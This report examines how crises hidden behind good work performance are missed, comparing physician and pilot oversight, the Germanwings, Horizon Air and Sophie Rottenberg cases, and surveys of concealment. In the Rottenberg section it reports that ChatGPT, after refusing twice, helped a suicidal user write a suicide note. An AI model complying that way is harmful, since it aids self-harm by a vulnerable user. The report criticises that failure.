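# Detecting psychological crisis in AI users who hide their decline behind good performance

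## Concealed decline and the institutions that try to notice it

Concealed decline is a worsening of mental health or substance use that a person hides while outward performance stays good. Medicine and aviation have worked on the problem longest, because a failing doctor or pilot can kill other people and both need official permission to work. In the United States, state medical societies began setting up programs for ill doctors in the 1970s, and aviation authorities require pilots to pass regular medical examinations. Companies that run AI chatbots now face a related problem. Their millions of users include people who have told no colleague, relative or doctor how bad things are. Some of these people tell the chatbot, while others use it every day for work and never mention it.

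Here, "high performers" means people who do demanding work and whose visible output stays good, such as a surgeon with an ordinary complication rate or a lawyer who meets every deadline. The term describes only their output, not their talent, rank or health.

### Illness, impairment and crisis

Illness is the presence of a disease, while impairment is the inability to do one's job safely because of illness or substance use. A person can be ill without being impaired. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the state bodies that license US doctors, builds its guidance on this distinction. Its *Policy on Physician Illness and Impairment*, which was new in May 2021 according to the American Society of Addiction Medicine (ASAM, 2021), treats impairment as a matter of degree that depends on the job. A tremor that would be fairly serious in a surgeon may not impair a psychiatrist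 at all. Disability is a separate legal category. *Physician Illness, Disability, and Impairment*, a 2022 statement from the Federation of State Physician Health Programs (FSPHP), notes that a doctor can meet the legal definition of disability and still practice safely.

FSPHP's *FAQs* states that illness usually precedes impairment, often by many years, and that most doctors who fall ill still function effectively in the earlier stages because of their training and dedication. The federation cites no study for either claim, and as the programs' own association it has a stake in early referral. Still, if the claims are even roughly right, a doctor can get worse for a long time without it showing in their work.

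A psychological crisis is a state of serious near-term danger. Examples are suicidal intent, psychosis (a loss of contact with reality, such as fixed false beliefs) and mania (abnormally high mood and energy, with little sleep and poor judgment). Suicidal ideation is a wider term that covers all thoughts of ending one's life, from passing wishes to be dead to active planning. Many people who have such thoughts are not in crisis.

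Crisis and impairment don't always occur together. A doctor with suicidal intent may treat patients competently that same morning, while a surgeon with a worsening tremor may be impaired but in no danger. Workplaces mostly monitor job performance, so they can miss a crisis that doesn't affect it. The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) lists signs that a doctor's substance use has become impairing, and more than half of them concern the job: lower productivity, apathy toward patients, more medical errors, irregular hours and complaints. By definition, a high performer doesn't show these. The other signs concern mood, appearance, physical health, social behavior and suicidal thinking, and a determined person can disguise most of them for a while. FSMB sensibly gives more weight to a cluster of signs than to an isolated event, but a person who keeps half the signs under control will rarely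 show a cluster.

### Who hides from whom

What anyone can detect depends on whom the person is hiding from, and three situations call for different methods.

Some people hide their decline from other people but tell a chatbot. For example, a trainee doctor might assure her supervisor that she is fine, then type at night that she would rather not wake up. Because she says this plainly, a classifier, meaning a model that marks whether a conversation shows a given sign such as suicide risk, has a fair chance of catching it. It is harder to respond without making her regret having written it.

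Other people hide their decline from both. A pilot may use a chatbot to study regulations and draft emails and never mention that he is drinking heavily. His conversations will contain at most indirect signs: sessions that drift toward four in the morning, a question about how long alcohol stays in the blood, a flatter tone than last month's. Each has innocent explanations, such as a night shift or curiosity, so a single sign is weak evidence. Often there will be no sign at all, and only the people who share his cockpit or his home will have any evidence.

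Some people do not recognize their own decline. "Concealed" is a loose term for this, since they are not deliberately hiding anything, but their colleagues may be just as unaware of it. Mania can feel like exceptional productivity, and a delusion can feel like a discovery. *Fact Checking Medical Myths in Aviation*, from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), separates sudden incapacitation, such as a seizure, from a subtle kind that builds up without the pilot being aware of it, and counts fatigue, depression and medication effects among the causes. IAMRA, the international association of medical regulators, also allows for doctors who lack the insight to recognize a risk to their patients. Direct questions fail with such people because they will sincerely answer that all is well. Their writing may reveal more than they realize, especially when someone can compare it with how they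 wrote before.

People also move between these situations. Someone who confides in a chatbot in March may say nothing to it in April if its response frightened them.

### How medicine and aviation look for illness

A physician health program is a US state-level body that evaluates doctors with health problems, refers them to treatment and monitors them, but does not treat them. Such programs operate in 47 states and the District of Columbia, according to the Federation of State Physician Health Programs, which also reports high recovery rates for the doctors they monitor. A case begins with a call from the doctor or from a worried colleague, relative, employer or licensing board. Staff gather information and may send the doctor to outside specialists for a full examination. After treatment, the doctor enters a monitoring agreement, which can include drug and alcohol testing and a workplace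 monitor. The Federation of State Medical Boards recommends two tracks, one voluntary and one mandated. On the voluntary track, the board does not learn the doctor's name, and if it wants reports on every participant, the program identifies these doctors by number. On the mandated track, the board has ordered the doctor to take part and receives reports by name. Voluntary participants lose confidentiality if they become a risk to the public, and may lose it if they seriously break the agreement. A program can act faster than a board because it needs only a reasonable concern to step in, while a board must build a case that can survive a legal challenge.

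Professional pilots need a medical certificate, an official finding of fitness that they must renew through examinations at fixed intervals. Under the US rules in eCFR's *§ 61.23 Medical certificates*, an airline captain needs a first-class certificate, which is valid for 12 months if the captain was under 40 at the examination and for six months otherwise. The contents of the FAA's *AME Guide*, the handbook for aviation medical examiners, indicate that applicants must report their medication, medical history and visits to health professionals in the past three years, and sign a declaration. The examiner carries out a physical examination, sometimes with a general check of mental state, and then issues the certificate, denies it or defers the decision to the FAA. After a deferral, the pilot may not fly until the decision is made.

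FAA puts initial deferrals at around 20% for mental health diagnoses, and final denials at 0.1 to 0.2% of applicants who disclose any health issue and complete the process. The second figure doesn't measure the risk that a pilot with depression will lose their career, because it covers every kind of health issue and leaves out anyone who gave up partway. The wait can also be long and expensive. An advisory committee of regulators, doctors, unions and industry groups described the costs in FAA's *Mental Health & Aviation Medical Clearances Aviation Rulemaking Committee Recommendation Report* (2024). At that time, a pilot who started an antidepressant or changed the dose had to wait six months.

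Both professions depend on self-report because no laboratory test shows suicidal intent, and an examiner who meets a captain once or twice a year sees someone who has had time to prepare. The FAA requires pilots to report any visit to a mental health professional and describes the entire system as "built on full disclosure by the applicant". Some applicants instead do what the committee's report calls "faking good". The FAA had asked the committee how to manage safety between a pilot's disclosure and the agency's decision, and the committee observed that this assumes the pilot disclosed anything at all.

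Doctors also have a duty to speak up about colleagues. FSMB concedes that boards cannot learn of every doctor who practices while impaired, so they must depend on doctors and others to report. The American College of Physicians holds that competence and self-regulation oblige doctors to recognize and address illness and impairment among physicians, as summarized in George Washington University's *Philip Candilis, MD, Authors Position Paper on Physician Impairment and Rehabilitation*.

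Pilots who must disclose a mental health condition risk their livelihood by doing so. Reuters' *US Senate approves legislation to address pilot, air traffic control mental health* (2026) reports that pilots often conceal conditions because they fear they could lose their license merely for seeking help. One response is the peer support program, a confidential service in which trained colleagues listen and guide a person to help. Another is to change the rules. *U.S. Senate Passes Aviation Mental Health Legislation* (Daleo, 2026) reports that the Senate unanimously passed two bills on September 25, 2026. One would lower barriers to treatment and speed up medical approvals, and the other would require a clear list of the medications that pilots may take.

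### What a chatbot company can see and do

An AI deployer is the company or institution that offers an AI system to users and decides how to monitor it. It has the text of the conversation and records of when sessions happen, how long they last and how often they recur. If the service keeps a history, it can also compare the conversation with earlier ones. It usually has some account data, such as an email address and a rough location. It cannot examine users, and from these records it often cannot tell a novelist's draft from a confession, or a question about a friend from a question about the user.

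The deployer can train its model to ask a direct question. It can also run a classifier in the background, send flagged conversations to human reviewers, and make referrals. A referral here means any step that points or connects a person to human help, such as giving them a helpline number or messaging a relative. The deployer's main sanction is to restrict or close the account, which also stops it from observing the person.

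The comparison with hospitals and airlines is weakest on authority, because a chatbot has no power to make a user get help. An airline can take a pilot off the schedule. Only a medical board can compel a doctor to join a physician health program, but FSPHP notes that an employer may mandate a referral and that a doctor who refuses will probably become known to the board, so even doctors who enter voluntarily may be under some pressure. A user can ignore a chatbot's suggestion to call a helpline or switch to a competitor's app. Hospitals and airlines also know who the person is, and their staff can notice when a colleague stops joining them for lunch and ask why.

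Medical boards and aviation regulators look for impairment because they protect patients and passengers, whereas a chatbot company is looking for crisis, and the person in danger is usually the user. FSMB says a loss of function merits a board's regulation only if it meaningfully limits the doctor's ability to provide safe care. A suicidal doctor whose care remains safe could fall below that threshold and still be the user a chatbot company most needs to notice.

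Some of the differences favor the chatbot. It cannot take away a license, so a user risks less by being honest with it, and it may see someone's writing every day. But users might be less candid if their employer provides the chatbot. A hospital that gives staff its own AI assistant would know the user's name and could act on a warning, so its doctors might tell the assistant no more than they tell the hospital.

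### Base rates and false alarms

Any method of detection, whether a questionnaire or a classifier, makes two kinds of mistake: it misses people and it flags the wrong ones. Take 1,000 users of whom 20 are in psychological crisis, and suppose a classifier produces these results (the numbers are invented):

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In crisis | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Not in crisis | 49 | 931 | 980 |
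| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

- The base rate, the share of a population that has the condition being looked for, is 20 in 1,000, or 2%.
- Sensitivity, the share of true cases that the test flags, is 16 in 20, or 80%.
- Specificity, the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves unflagged, is 931 in 980, or 95%.
- Positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are true cases, is 16 in 65, or about 25%.

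So a classifier that sounds accurate is wrong about three of every four people it flags. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The result depends heavily on the base rate. If only one of the 1,000 users were in crisis, the same classifier would still raise about 50 false alarms, and its positive predictive value would fall below 2%. It is easy to use the wrong base rate. For a classifier that reads this week's conversations, the right one is the share of people in crisis this week. FSPHP estimates that about a third of doctors will at some point in their careers have a condition that could affect their ability to practice safely, but the share in crisis in a given week must be far smaller.

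The harm from a false alarm depends on the referral that follows. Showing a helpline number to 49 people who do not need it is a minor nuisance, but messaging their families is more serious.

The table does not show the effect of concealment. Suppose that 15 of the 20 people in crisis tell the chatbot and five hide it. A classifier that catches all 15 and one of the five has a sensitivity of 80% overall but only 20% among those who hide it. The lower figure is hard to measure in practice because it requires a list of true cases, and people who hid their crisis from everyone are unlikely to be on it.

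## What case investigations show about missed warning signs

Some hidden crises come to light after a death or near-disaster, when investigators, courts or relatives obtain medical files and private messages. They can use these records to work out who knew what, who could have acted, and where information stopped being passed on. Three cases have unusually full records: an airline co-pilot who crashed his aircraft in 2015, an off-duty captain who tried to shut down an airliner's engines in 2023, and a young woman who died by suicide in 2025 after confiding in OpenAI's ChatGPT.

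### Germanwings Flight 9525

On March 24, 2015, the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf waited until he was alone in the cockpit, then deliberately flew the aircraft into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. The fullest account of his medical history is in the *Final Report* (2016) by BEA, the French authority that investigates civil aviation accidents. BEA amended the report's medical section in June 2025.

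The co-pilot received his first medical certificate in April 2008, without restrictions. That August he fell into a severe depression with suicidal ideation, and in November he broke off his pilot training. When his certificate came up for renewal in April 2009, the aeromedical center of Lufthansa, Germanwings' parent company, identified the depression and withheld the certificate. In July his own psychiatrist declared him entirely healthy. A psychiatrist working for the center agreed that the episode was over, and the center issued a certificate with a waiver that would become invalid if the depression returned.

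The system caught the first episode, but the follow-up was much weaker because the waiver did not require him to see a psychiatrist again or have more frequent examinations. The center's examiners renewed the certificate every year until July 2014. All of them knew about the earlier depression and judged his mental state in the standard way, by talking with him and observing his behavior. Nothing he told them raised concern. There may have been nothing to find, since the new symptoms BEA describes began about five months after the last examination.

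His flying showed no warning signs either. Instructors and examiners rated him above standard in training and in later checks, and he passed a proficiency check in October 2014. None of the pilots and instructors BEA interviewed about his last months had been concerned about his behavior in flight.

In December 2014 he began seeing doctors about his eyesight and sleep, and several eye specialists found no physical cause. The next table covers his medical visits in 2015. A "sick note" is a doctor's certificate that he should stay off work, which he was supposed to pass on to the airline. BEA identifies the private physicians only by letter.

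| Date in 2015 | Doctor | What the doctor did | What reached the airline |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 17 | Physician B | Wrote a sick note for 8 days | Nothing |
| February 17 | Physician C | Referred him to a psychotherapist and a psychiatrist | Nothing |
| February 22 | Physician C | Wrote a sick note for 3 days | Sick leave, February 22–24 |
| February 24 | Psychiatrist | Prescribed an antidepressant | Nothing |
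| March 9 | Physician D | Wrote a sick note, end date unknown | Nothing |
| March 10 | Physician C | Referred him to a psychiatric hospital for possible psychosis | Nothing |
| March 12 | Physician C | Wrote a sick note for 19 days | Nothing |
| March 16 | Psychiatrist | Prescribed more medication | Nothing |
| March 18 | Physician E | Wrote a sick note for 5 days | Sick leave, March 16–22 |

The 19-day sick note would have kept him from flying on March 24. He withheld it, got a five-day note from a different doctor, and was back at work on March 23. Germanwings therefore knew that he had been ill but had no way to know what the illness was.

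Physician C had seen enough to suspect psychosis. BEA thinks the doctors probably knew their patient's profession and probably assumed that he would not go to work. Under German law, a doctor who broke confidentiality could face up to a year in prison. There was an exception for averting an "imminent danger", but nobody had defined the term for this situation. BEA surveyed practice in several countries and found that when the law leaves such terms undefined, doctors tend to stay silent until the threat is unmistakable. Canada, Israel and Norway, by contrast, require doctors to report.

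This reconstruction is incomplete because the co-pilot's relatives and private physicians used their right to refuse interviews. BEA could establish that nobody had alerted the airline or the authorities, but not what the family had noticed. *Pilot accused of trying to shut down plane engines* (Levinson, 2023) reports that his internet searches in his last days suggested he wanted to take his own life. If so, his search history was more direct evidence than anything his colleagues saw.

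European rules required the co-pilot himself to consult an aeromedical examiner if his health declined or he started regular medication. BEA is confident that he knew he was unfit, because he kept seeking treatment and wrote to his psychiatrist about the extra medication he was taking. It suggests several reasons why he didn't report this. His illness had probably damaged his judgment. Flying was also his ambition and gave him status, and he had borrowed about €41,000 to pay for his training. If he became permanently unfit to fly, an insurance policy would have paid him a lump sum of about €59,000, roughly what the training had cost him, but he had no insurance for his future salary. In a December 2014 email, he complained that the waiver for his earlier depression was making it hard to buy that insurance, which meant he stood to lose more money by reporting another episode.

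These explanations call for different remedies. Better insurance might sway a pilot who keeps quiet after weighing the consequences, but it would do little for one who has lost contact with reality. BEA acknowledges that self-declaration relies on the judgment that such an illness impairs. The evidence fits a mixture of these explanations. Handing in the short sick notes but withholding the long one looks calculated. Yet most of the experts BEA consulted thought the records were consistent with psychotic depression, though they stressed that they could not make a firm diagnosis.

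BEA did not recommend in-depth psychiatric testing for every pilot. The specialists it consulted said that sudden psychosis is rare, that nobody can predict its onset, and that pilots can hide an illness from the tests. Universal testing would also produce false alarms, grounding healthy pilots while they waited for evaluations they didn't need. BEA did think that closer checks were worthwhile for pilots with a known history of mental illness, though it admitted that nobody had shown they would reduce the risk enough.

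BEA's *D-AIPX Final Report Presentation* (2016) sets out all eleven recommendations, most of them addressed to the European Aviation Safety Agency:

- Attach follow-up conditions to the certificate of any pilot with a psychiatric history.
- Define when a doctor must inform the authorities about a patient, and protect doctors who do so.
- Soften the financial and career consequences of losing a license for medical reasons.
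- Allow pilots to fly on certain antidepressants under medical supervision.
- Promote peer support programs, which European rules have since made compulsory for airlines.
- Collect data on pilots who become incapacitated in flight, particularly for psychological reasons.

BEA asked for these measures to be adopted together and warned that adopting only some could backfire. If doctors had to report pilots but nobody protected the pilots' income, pilots would have a new reason to avoid doctors.

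Peer support was already available at Germanwings, but BEA found no record that the co-pilot used it. In about three months, he had six documented periods of sickness and flew on 35 days. His colleagues would have had difficulty noticing a change because airline pilots may share a cockpit with the same person only a few times.

### Horizon Air Flight 2059

Joseph Emerson's wife knew he was depressed. She had suggested that he talk to somebody and asked whether he could take medication. She told Levinson that he answered, "I can't be out of work. We have to pay a mortgage."

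On October 22, 2023, Emerson, an off-duty Alaska Airlines captain, was traveling home in the spare cockpit seat of a Horizon Air flight from Everett, Washington, to San Francisco. He announced that he was not OK and pulled on the handles that shut down the engines. The two pilots grabbed his hands before he could pull the handles all the way. The engines kept running, and the aircraft landed safely in Portland with more than 80 people on board.

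Emerson's closest friend, also a pilot, had died in 2018, and Emerson's wife said his depression worsened around each anniversary. He told ABC News' *Former Alaska Airlines pilot who tried to shut down engines in-flight* that he had used alcohol to treat it. The Chronicle's *Lie to Fly explores case of pilot accused* describes a documentary in which he recalls that a therapist once brought up antidepressants, but he refused because he believed he could not fly while taking them. He therefore had some professional help, which complicates Levinson's picture of a man who tried to work on himself instead of seeking it.

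He was wrong about the rule, because the FAA had allowed pilots to take certain antidepressants since 2010, but he was not far wrong about the consequences of seeking treatment. An airline captain who followed the official route told Levinson that the medication worked within six weeks but that getting back into the cockpit took three years. In *Former pilot pleads to criminal charges after endangering flight over Oregon skies*, Wilson and Martinez (2025) report that Capt. Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for a pilots' union, likewise said approval could take years. FAA officials replied that most mental health conditions, if treated, do not disqualify a pilot.

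Alaska Airlines trusted Emerson, one of its captains. It had made him its safety representative at San Francisco's airport, and he had spent several years in its training department. In 2023 he had to retrain on a different type of aircraft, which kept him away from home for most of the week, and he would have lost his job if he failed. He had his latest medical examination that September, a month before the flight, according to FAA records cited by KTVZ. The airline said his certification had never been denied, suspended or revoked.

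In the last two days, more people knew that something was wrong. Emerson spent the weekend with friends commemorating the dead pilot, and the group took psychedelic mushrooms on the Friday night. By Sunday he had been awake for more than 40 hours. He told ABC News that he grew more afraid of never reaching home on the drive to the airport, and that when he texted a friend from his cockpit seat, the friend suggested breathing exercises. The friend knew that Emerson was struggling, but the pilots sitting in front of him did not. The airline said its crew had observed no signs of impairment that would have barred him from the cockpit (Rush, 2025, *Off-duty pilot who tried to cut a flight's engines midair*).

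It is unclear how much the untreated depression contributed to the incident. Emerson says he had become convinced that he was dreaming and pulled the handles to wake himself up. His lawyers attributed this to a disorder that made the effects of the mushrooms last for days instead of hours, and the federal judge treated those lasting effects as central to the case, according to CBS News' *Joseph Emerson, off-duty pilot who tried to cut plane's engines midflight*. Earlier treatment might have kept him away from the mushrooms. Popular accounts that blame his fear of the FAA leave out the drug and the lost sleep. Emerson also told much of his story while awaiting trial and setting up a nonprofit for pilots' mental health, so he had reasons to emphasize the barriers to care. His wife's account from the week of the incident does support what he said about money.

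Prosecutors first charged him with 83 counts of attempted murder, which a grand jury reduced to 83 misdemeanor counts of reckless endangerment and one felony count of endangering an aircraft. In September 2025 he pleaded no contest to the reduced charges and guilty to a federal charge of interfering with a flight crew. The state court sentenced him to the 50 days in jail he had already served, five years of probation and 664 hours of community service, and ordered him to pay more than $60,000 in restitution. Federal prosecutors had asked for a year in prison, but in November the judge gave him three years of supervised release and no further time in custody.

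His wife was probably the person best placed to act earlier. The FAA can ground a pilot after a relative or coworker reports a concern, as KTVZ noted, but such a report would have risked the income that paid her mortgage. BEA had anticipated this difficulty in 2016, when it proposed that pilots' families be able to turn to peer support groups, provided they could trust the groups to protect the pilot's career.

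### Sophie Rottenberg

Both pilots hid their condition from people who could stop them from working. Sophie Rottenberg did not risk losing a license, and she hid her condition from people who had been trying to help her.

Rottenberg was 29 and had worked as a public health policy analyst in Washington. She quit in 2024, spent the summer traveling and climbed Kilimanjaro. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, calls her driven and success-oriented in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026). In an essay for *The New York Times*, Reiley wrote that her daughter had appeared "largely problem-free", a phrase quoted in Tangermann's *Woman Kills Herself After Talking to OpenAI's AI Therapist*.

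That fall she complained of anxiety and poor sleep, which her parents put down to the job hunt. Around Thanksgiving she used the word depression for the first time. She moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York, and they did much of what worried families are usually advised to do. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression and has had it himself, helped her find a therapist, and her parents took her to doctors about her physical complaints. She died by suicide in early February 2025. Neither her parents nor her best friend had known how bad things were, and Reiley says the therapist had no idea she was suicidal.

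So people knew something of her condition, but she concealed how severe it was. The same is true of the two pilots. The co-pilot told doctors about his eyes and his sleep, and Emerson's family and friends knew about his grief. In each case, the people around them had a true but incomplete explanation, which may have made it harder to suspect anything worse.

Rottenberg's ChatGPT conversations contained the rest. She had given the chatbot a prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. Her best friend found the conversations about six months after Rottenberg's death, when the friend asked to look through her laptop, according to RNZ's *The AI chatbot helped her write a suicide note*. Reiley shared the nearly 1,800-page log with NPR. Most of it is everyday use such as recipes, cover letters and names for a puppy. But Rottenberg also asked repeatedly about psychiatric medication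 and told the chatbot plainly that she was having suicidal thoughts.

The chatbot did point her to human help. It praised her courage and suggested six steps, including talking to a therapist, asking a doctor about medication, making a safety plan, listing trusted friends to contact, and calling 988, the US crisis line. NPR could not establish whether she called. When she asked for help with a suicide note, the chatbot refused twice but complied the third time, which is hard to defend on any view of what a chatbot should do.

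Rottenberg said openly that she was suicidal and the chatbot's reply addressed it, so the main failure was in the response rather than in detection. Critics fault different parts of that response. Reiley thinks her daughter found the advice easy to ignore because it came as a long list, and she faults the chatbot for never assessing how likely an attempt was. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log for NPR, would have asked first about the suicidal thoughts, and also why Rottenberg did not want to tell her therapist. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, argues that a person who intends to die needs a connection to a trained human, and that these tools do not provide one. Whiteside's point seems the most useful for someone in Rottenberg's position, because she already had a therapist and advice to find one did not address the shame that kept her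 from confiding in them.

Reiley believes the chatbot made her daughter less likely to open up to anyone else. Without it, she says, more of Rottenberg's distress would have shown in her relationships with her friend, her therapist and her parents, and she might still be alive. This is plausible, because confiding in something that never looks alarmed may relieve enough distress for someone to put off a harder conversation. Rottenberg did confide in the chatbot for months while the people around her heard far less. But the log is equally consistent with her being so ashamed that she would have told nobody if she hadn't had the chatbot. Reiley describes how shameful it was for her daughter, who "radiated competency", to be falling apart. One case can't show which explanation is right. That would take a comparison between similar people with and without a chatbot to confide in.

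The information stayed in the chat log. OpenAI says it has since strengthened how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. In May 2026 it introduced Trusted Contact, an optional feature that can alert someone the user has chosen in advance.

### Hindsight and missing denominators

Once the outcome is known, ordinary facts can look like warnings. On the outbound flight that morning, the Germanwings co-pilot, again alone in the cockpit, briefly changed an autopilot setting, which BEA thinks may have been a rehearsal. The change did not alter the aircraft's path, and French controllers' screens did not display the setting. Investigators recognized it as a possible sign only after reading the flight recorder. Reiley remembers that her daughter was slow to get up in the mornings and had clearly been on her phone for a while. That detail is painful now, but it would have described many healthy 29-year-olds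 that winter.

A sign is useful only if it is more common among people in crisis than among everyone else, and a case file contains no information about everyone else. To judge whether six periods of sickness in three months should have alarmed Germanwings, investigators would need to know how many of its other pilots were sick as often with ordinary illnesses such as flu. Carl Eisen, a retired airline pilot, made a similar point about depression to Levinson. In a 2016 survey, 12.6% of commercial pilots met the threshold for depression, so by Eisen's reckoning about one airliner in four has a depressed pilot at the controls. If that were dangerous in itself, he said, "airplanes would be raining out of the sky". In the same survey, 4.1% reported suicidal thoughts within the past two weeks. At an airline with 5,000 pilots, that would be about 205 people, almost none of whom would ever harm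 a passenger.

OpenAI has reported that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users have conversations that contain explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. NPR applied that share to the company's figure of 900 million users and got about 1.35 million people a week. The 1,800 pages from one of them cannot show how many of the others died, recovered without help, or called a crisis line because the chatbot suggested it.

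The cases that become known are also a skewed sample. Rottenberg's log surfaced because a friend asked to see a laptop and because her mother was a journalist willing to publish. A user who told a chatbot first and a therapist the next day would not make the news. Studies of pilots' mental health have the same problem, since they mostly capture people who were referred for evaluation or had bad outcomes, according to Pinsky, Guina and colleagues (2020) in *Psychiatry and Fitness to Fly After Germanwings*. When BEA searched for comparable events, it found that reluctance to report, medical confidentiality and pending court cases had hidden much of the evidence.

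Germanwings is unusual even among pilot suicides. Pinsky and colleagues put suicide at between 0.33% and 1.42% of fatal aviation incidents, and most of these deaths involved private pilots who flew their own aircraft and usually killed nobody else. In that wider group, 60% had told someone about suicidal thoughts. The figure may be too high, because relatives search their memories after a death, or too low, because some of those who were told will never admit it. Still, it suggests that pilots who tell nobody may be less typical than the famous cases imply, and that many warnings are heard by another person but not passed on.

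## What anonymous surveys show about how much is hidden, and why

Unlike case files, anonymous surveys can reach people who have told nobody about their symptoms, and they include healthy people as well as ill ones. Researchers have run them among pilots, soldiers and doctors. The results depend on who chooses to answer, and a high score is not a diagnosis.

### Pilots

The figures of 12.6% for depression and 4.1% for suicidal thoughts among commercial pilots come from Wu, Donnelly-McLay and colleagues (2016), in *Airplane pilot mental health and suicidal thoughts*. They invited pilots through unions, airlines, newsletters and advertisements between April and December 2015. They collected no names or internet addresses and presented the survey as a study of pilots' general health. Of the 3,485 people who started it, 1,837 finished.

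The survey included the PHQ-9, a questionnaire that asks how often a person has had each of nine symptoms of depression in the past two weeks. Of the 1,848 pilots who answered it, 233 scored 10 or more out of 27, a common threshold for probable depression. Seventy-five pilots had thought during those two weeks that they would be better off dead, or of hurting themselves. Fifty-six of them had these thoughts on "several days", and ten had them nearly every day. The question includes passing wishes to be dead, so many of the 75 were probably not in crisis.

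Only 57 participants (3.1%) had ever been diagnosed with depression, although this count treats anyone who skipped the question as undiagnosed. Only 4.3% said their symptoms made it very or extremely difficult to work, manage at home or get along with people. Most of the 233 were therefore coping by their own account, as one would expect of high performers.

The 12.6% needs careful handling. Wu and colleagues cite a sensitivity and a specificity of 88% for the PHQ-9 at this threshold. With that specificity, the questionnaire would flag 12% of a group in which nobody was depressed. The true share can be estimated as:

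true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With both values at 88%, the formula gives a true share of less than 1%. That is probably too low, because the specificity comes from studies of clinic patients, and working pilots are likely to have fewer symptoms that resemble depression. If the specificity among pilots were 95%, the true share would be about 9%. The same survey result therefore fits very different rates of depression, depending on the specificity among pilots, which nobody has measured.

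The figure could be too low if depressed pilots gave up on the half-hour survey, or too high if they were more inclined to take part. Wu and colleagues discuss both possibilities. They are less careful when they conclude that hundreds of pilots are flying with depression and without the possibility of treatment because they fear for their careers. They acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that their survey did not measure access to treatment.

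The Aerospace Medical Association's published criticism was mild. In *Aerospace medical association letter to the editor*, Scarpa (2017) wrote for the association's working group on pilot mental health. He welcomed the study and credited the paper with stating its limitations, but complained that the press release had left them out. In their reply, the researchers agreed with the association's recommendations, including "safe zones" where pilots can report problems, but did not mention the press release.

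A French survey found a similar rate of depressive symptoms with a different questionnaire. Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues (2025), in *Mental health of airline pilots in France*, emailed every member of the country's main pilots' union in fall 2022 and analyzed 1,220 anonymous responses, probably from about a fifth of the membership. They found that 13.1% had depressive symptoms, 25.4% had symptoms of anxiety and 40.1% drank at a level that suggests misuse. Only 2.7% reported thoughts of suicide in the past year, fewer than Wu and colleagues found over two weeks. A longer period should produce a higher figure, so the difference is probably due largely to how the question was worded.

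In the French survey, 28.3% of pilots said they did not report psychological symptoms to their medical examiner because they feared losing their certificate. A fifth of the sample skipped that question, and among those who answered it the share was 36%. Concealment was more common among the most anxious pilots. Of those who said they concealed symptoms, 24% had anxiety scores in the highest band, compared with 6% of the others.

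Many French pilots did seek help, but mostly from people who could not ground them. In the past year, 114 had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist, while only 21 had consulted an occupational physician or medical examiner.

The largest of these surveys covers all kinds of health problems. *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from the pilots' union ALPA, describes the study, which the physician William Hoffman and six colleagues published in 2022. Of 3,765 US pilots, 56.1% had at some time avoided healthcare, mainly because they feared losing their medical certificate. "Avoidance" included hiding a prescription and flying with a new symptom that the pilot thought needed a doctor. A narrower group, 26.8%, had misrepresented or withheld information. The pilots were volunteers who saw advertisements on social media or at US Air Force clinics, according to Practical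 Neurology, and many were not airline pilots. The 56.1% therefore cannot be read as the share of airline pilots who hide a mental illness, because it could include a pilot who flew once with an untreated sore shoulder.

For *Flying Under the Radar*, Pitts and Faulconer (2023) adapted Hoffman's questions to mental health and surveyed student pilots at one US university. Of 256 respondents, 67.7% had worried that seeking mental healthcare might affect their medical certificate, and 29.3% admitted withholding mental health information from aviation medical staff. This suggests that some pilots learn to withhold such information before they have an airline career to lose. However, only about one student in ten responded, and those with a personal interest in the subject may have been more likely to respond.

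### What changes when people give their names

Pasha and Stokes (2018), in *Reflecting on the Germanwings Disaster*, reviewed 20 studies of commercial pilots and found depression rates ranging from 1.9% to 12.6%. The lowest rate came from New Zealand pilots who filled in a medical questionnaire under their own names when they renewed their certificates, and the highest came from Wu and colleagues' anonymous survey. Wu and colleagues also cite a rate of 0.06% from the medical records of US Air Force pilots.

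Concealment may not explain the whole gap, because these studies measured different things. The PHQ-9 measures recent symptoms, whereas medical records count diagnoses, and many people with symptoms never see a doctor for reasons unrelated to their careers. The studies also cover different countries, years and kinds of pilot. Results differ even among anonymous surveys. One from Brazil, which Pasha and Stokes include, found common mental disorders in only 6.7% of pilots.

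Blood and tissue tests don't depend on how a survey question is worded. Pasha and Stokes describe US studies of pilots who died in civil aviation accidents between 1990 and 2001, when the rules did not allow pilots to take antidepressants. Laboratory tests found a common type of antidepressant in 61 of them. Investigators located aviation medical records for 59 of these pilots, and 56 had never reported taking the drug. This is direct evidence of concealment, but only among pilots who took antidepressants and died in accidents, when an honest answer could have ended their flying.

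Medical records allow a similar check on living people. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, compared the health forms that US service members completed before deploying to Afghanistan with their medical records. Among those with a recent diagnosis on record, only 48.2% reported on the form that they had sought mental healthcare in the past year. Some of the others may have forgotten, or thought that a brief visit didn't count, but the military already had their diagnoses on file.

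Neither check shows how people would have answered anonymously. A US Army study came closer to showing this by asking soldiers the same questions on the record and anonymously. All soldiers returning from deployment must complete a health assessment that goes into their medical record. Col. Christopher Warner and colleagues asked 2,500 soldiers from a brigade leaving Iraq to fill in an anonymous form as well, and 1,712 did. Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems* reports the results, which the table below shows alongside those of a British study.

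| Group and problem | Named form | Anonymous form |
|---|---|---|
| US soldiers: depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) | 4.2% | 12.1% |
| US soldiers: suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% |
| US soldiers: worry about conflict with spouse or family | 5.4% | 8.6% |
| UK troops: probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| UK troops: symptoms of common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% |

If the two US columns describe the same kinds of soldier, the routine assessment missed about two in three of those with depression or PTSD and three in four of those with suicidal thoughts. But the anonymous form was voluntary, and soldiers with problems may have been more eager to complete it. That could explain part of the difference, but the effect would have to be very strong to explain a fourfold difference.

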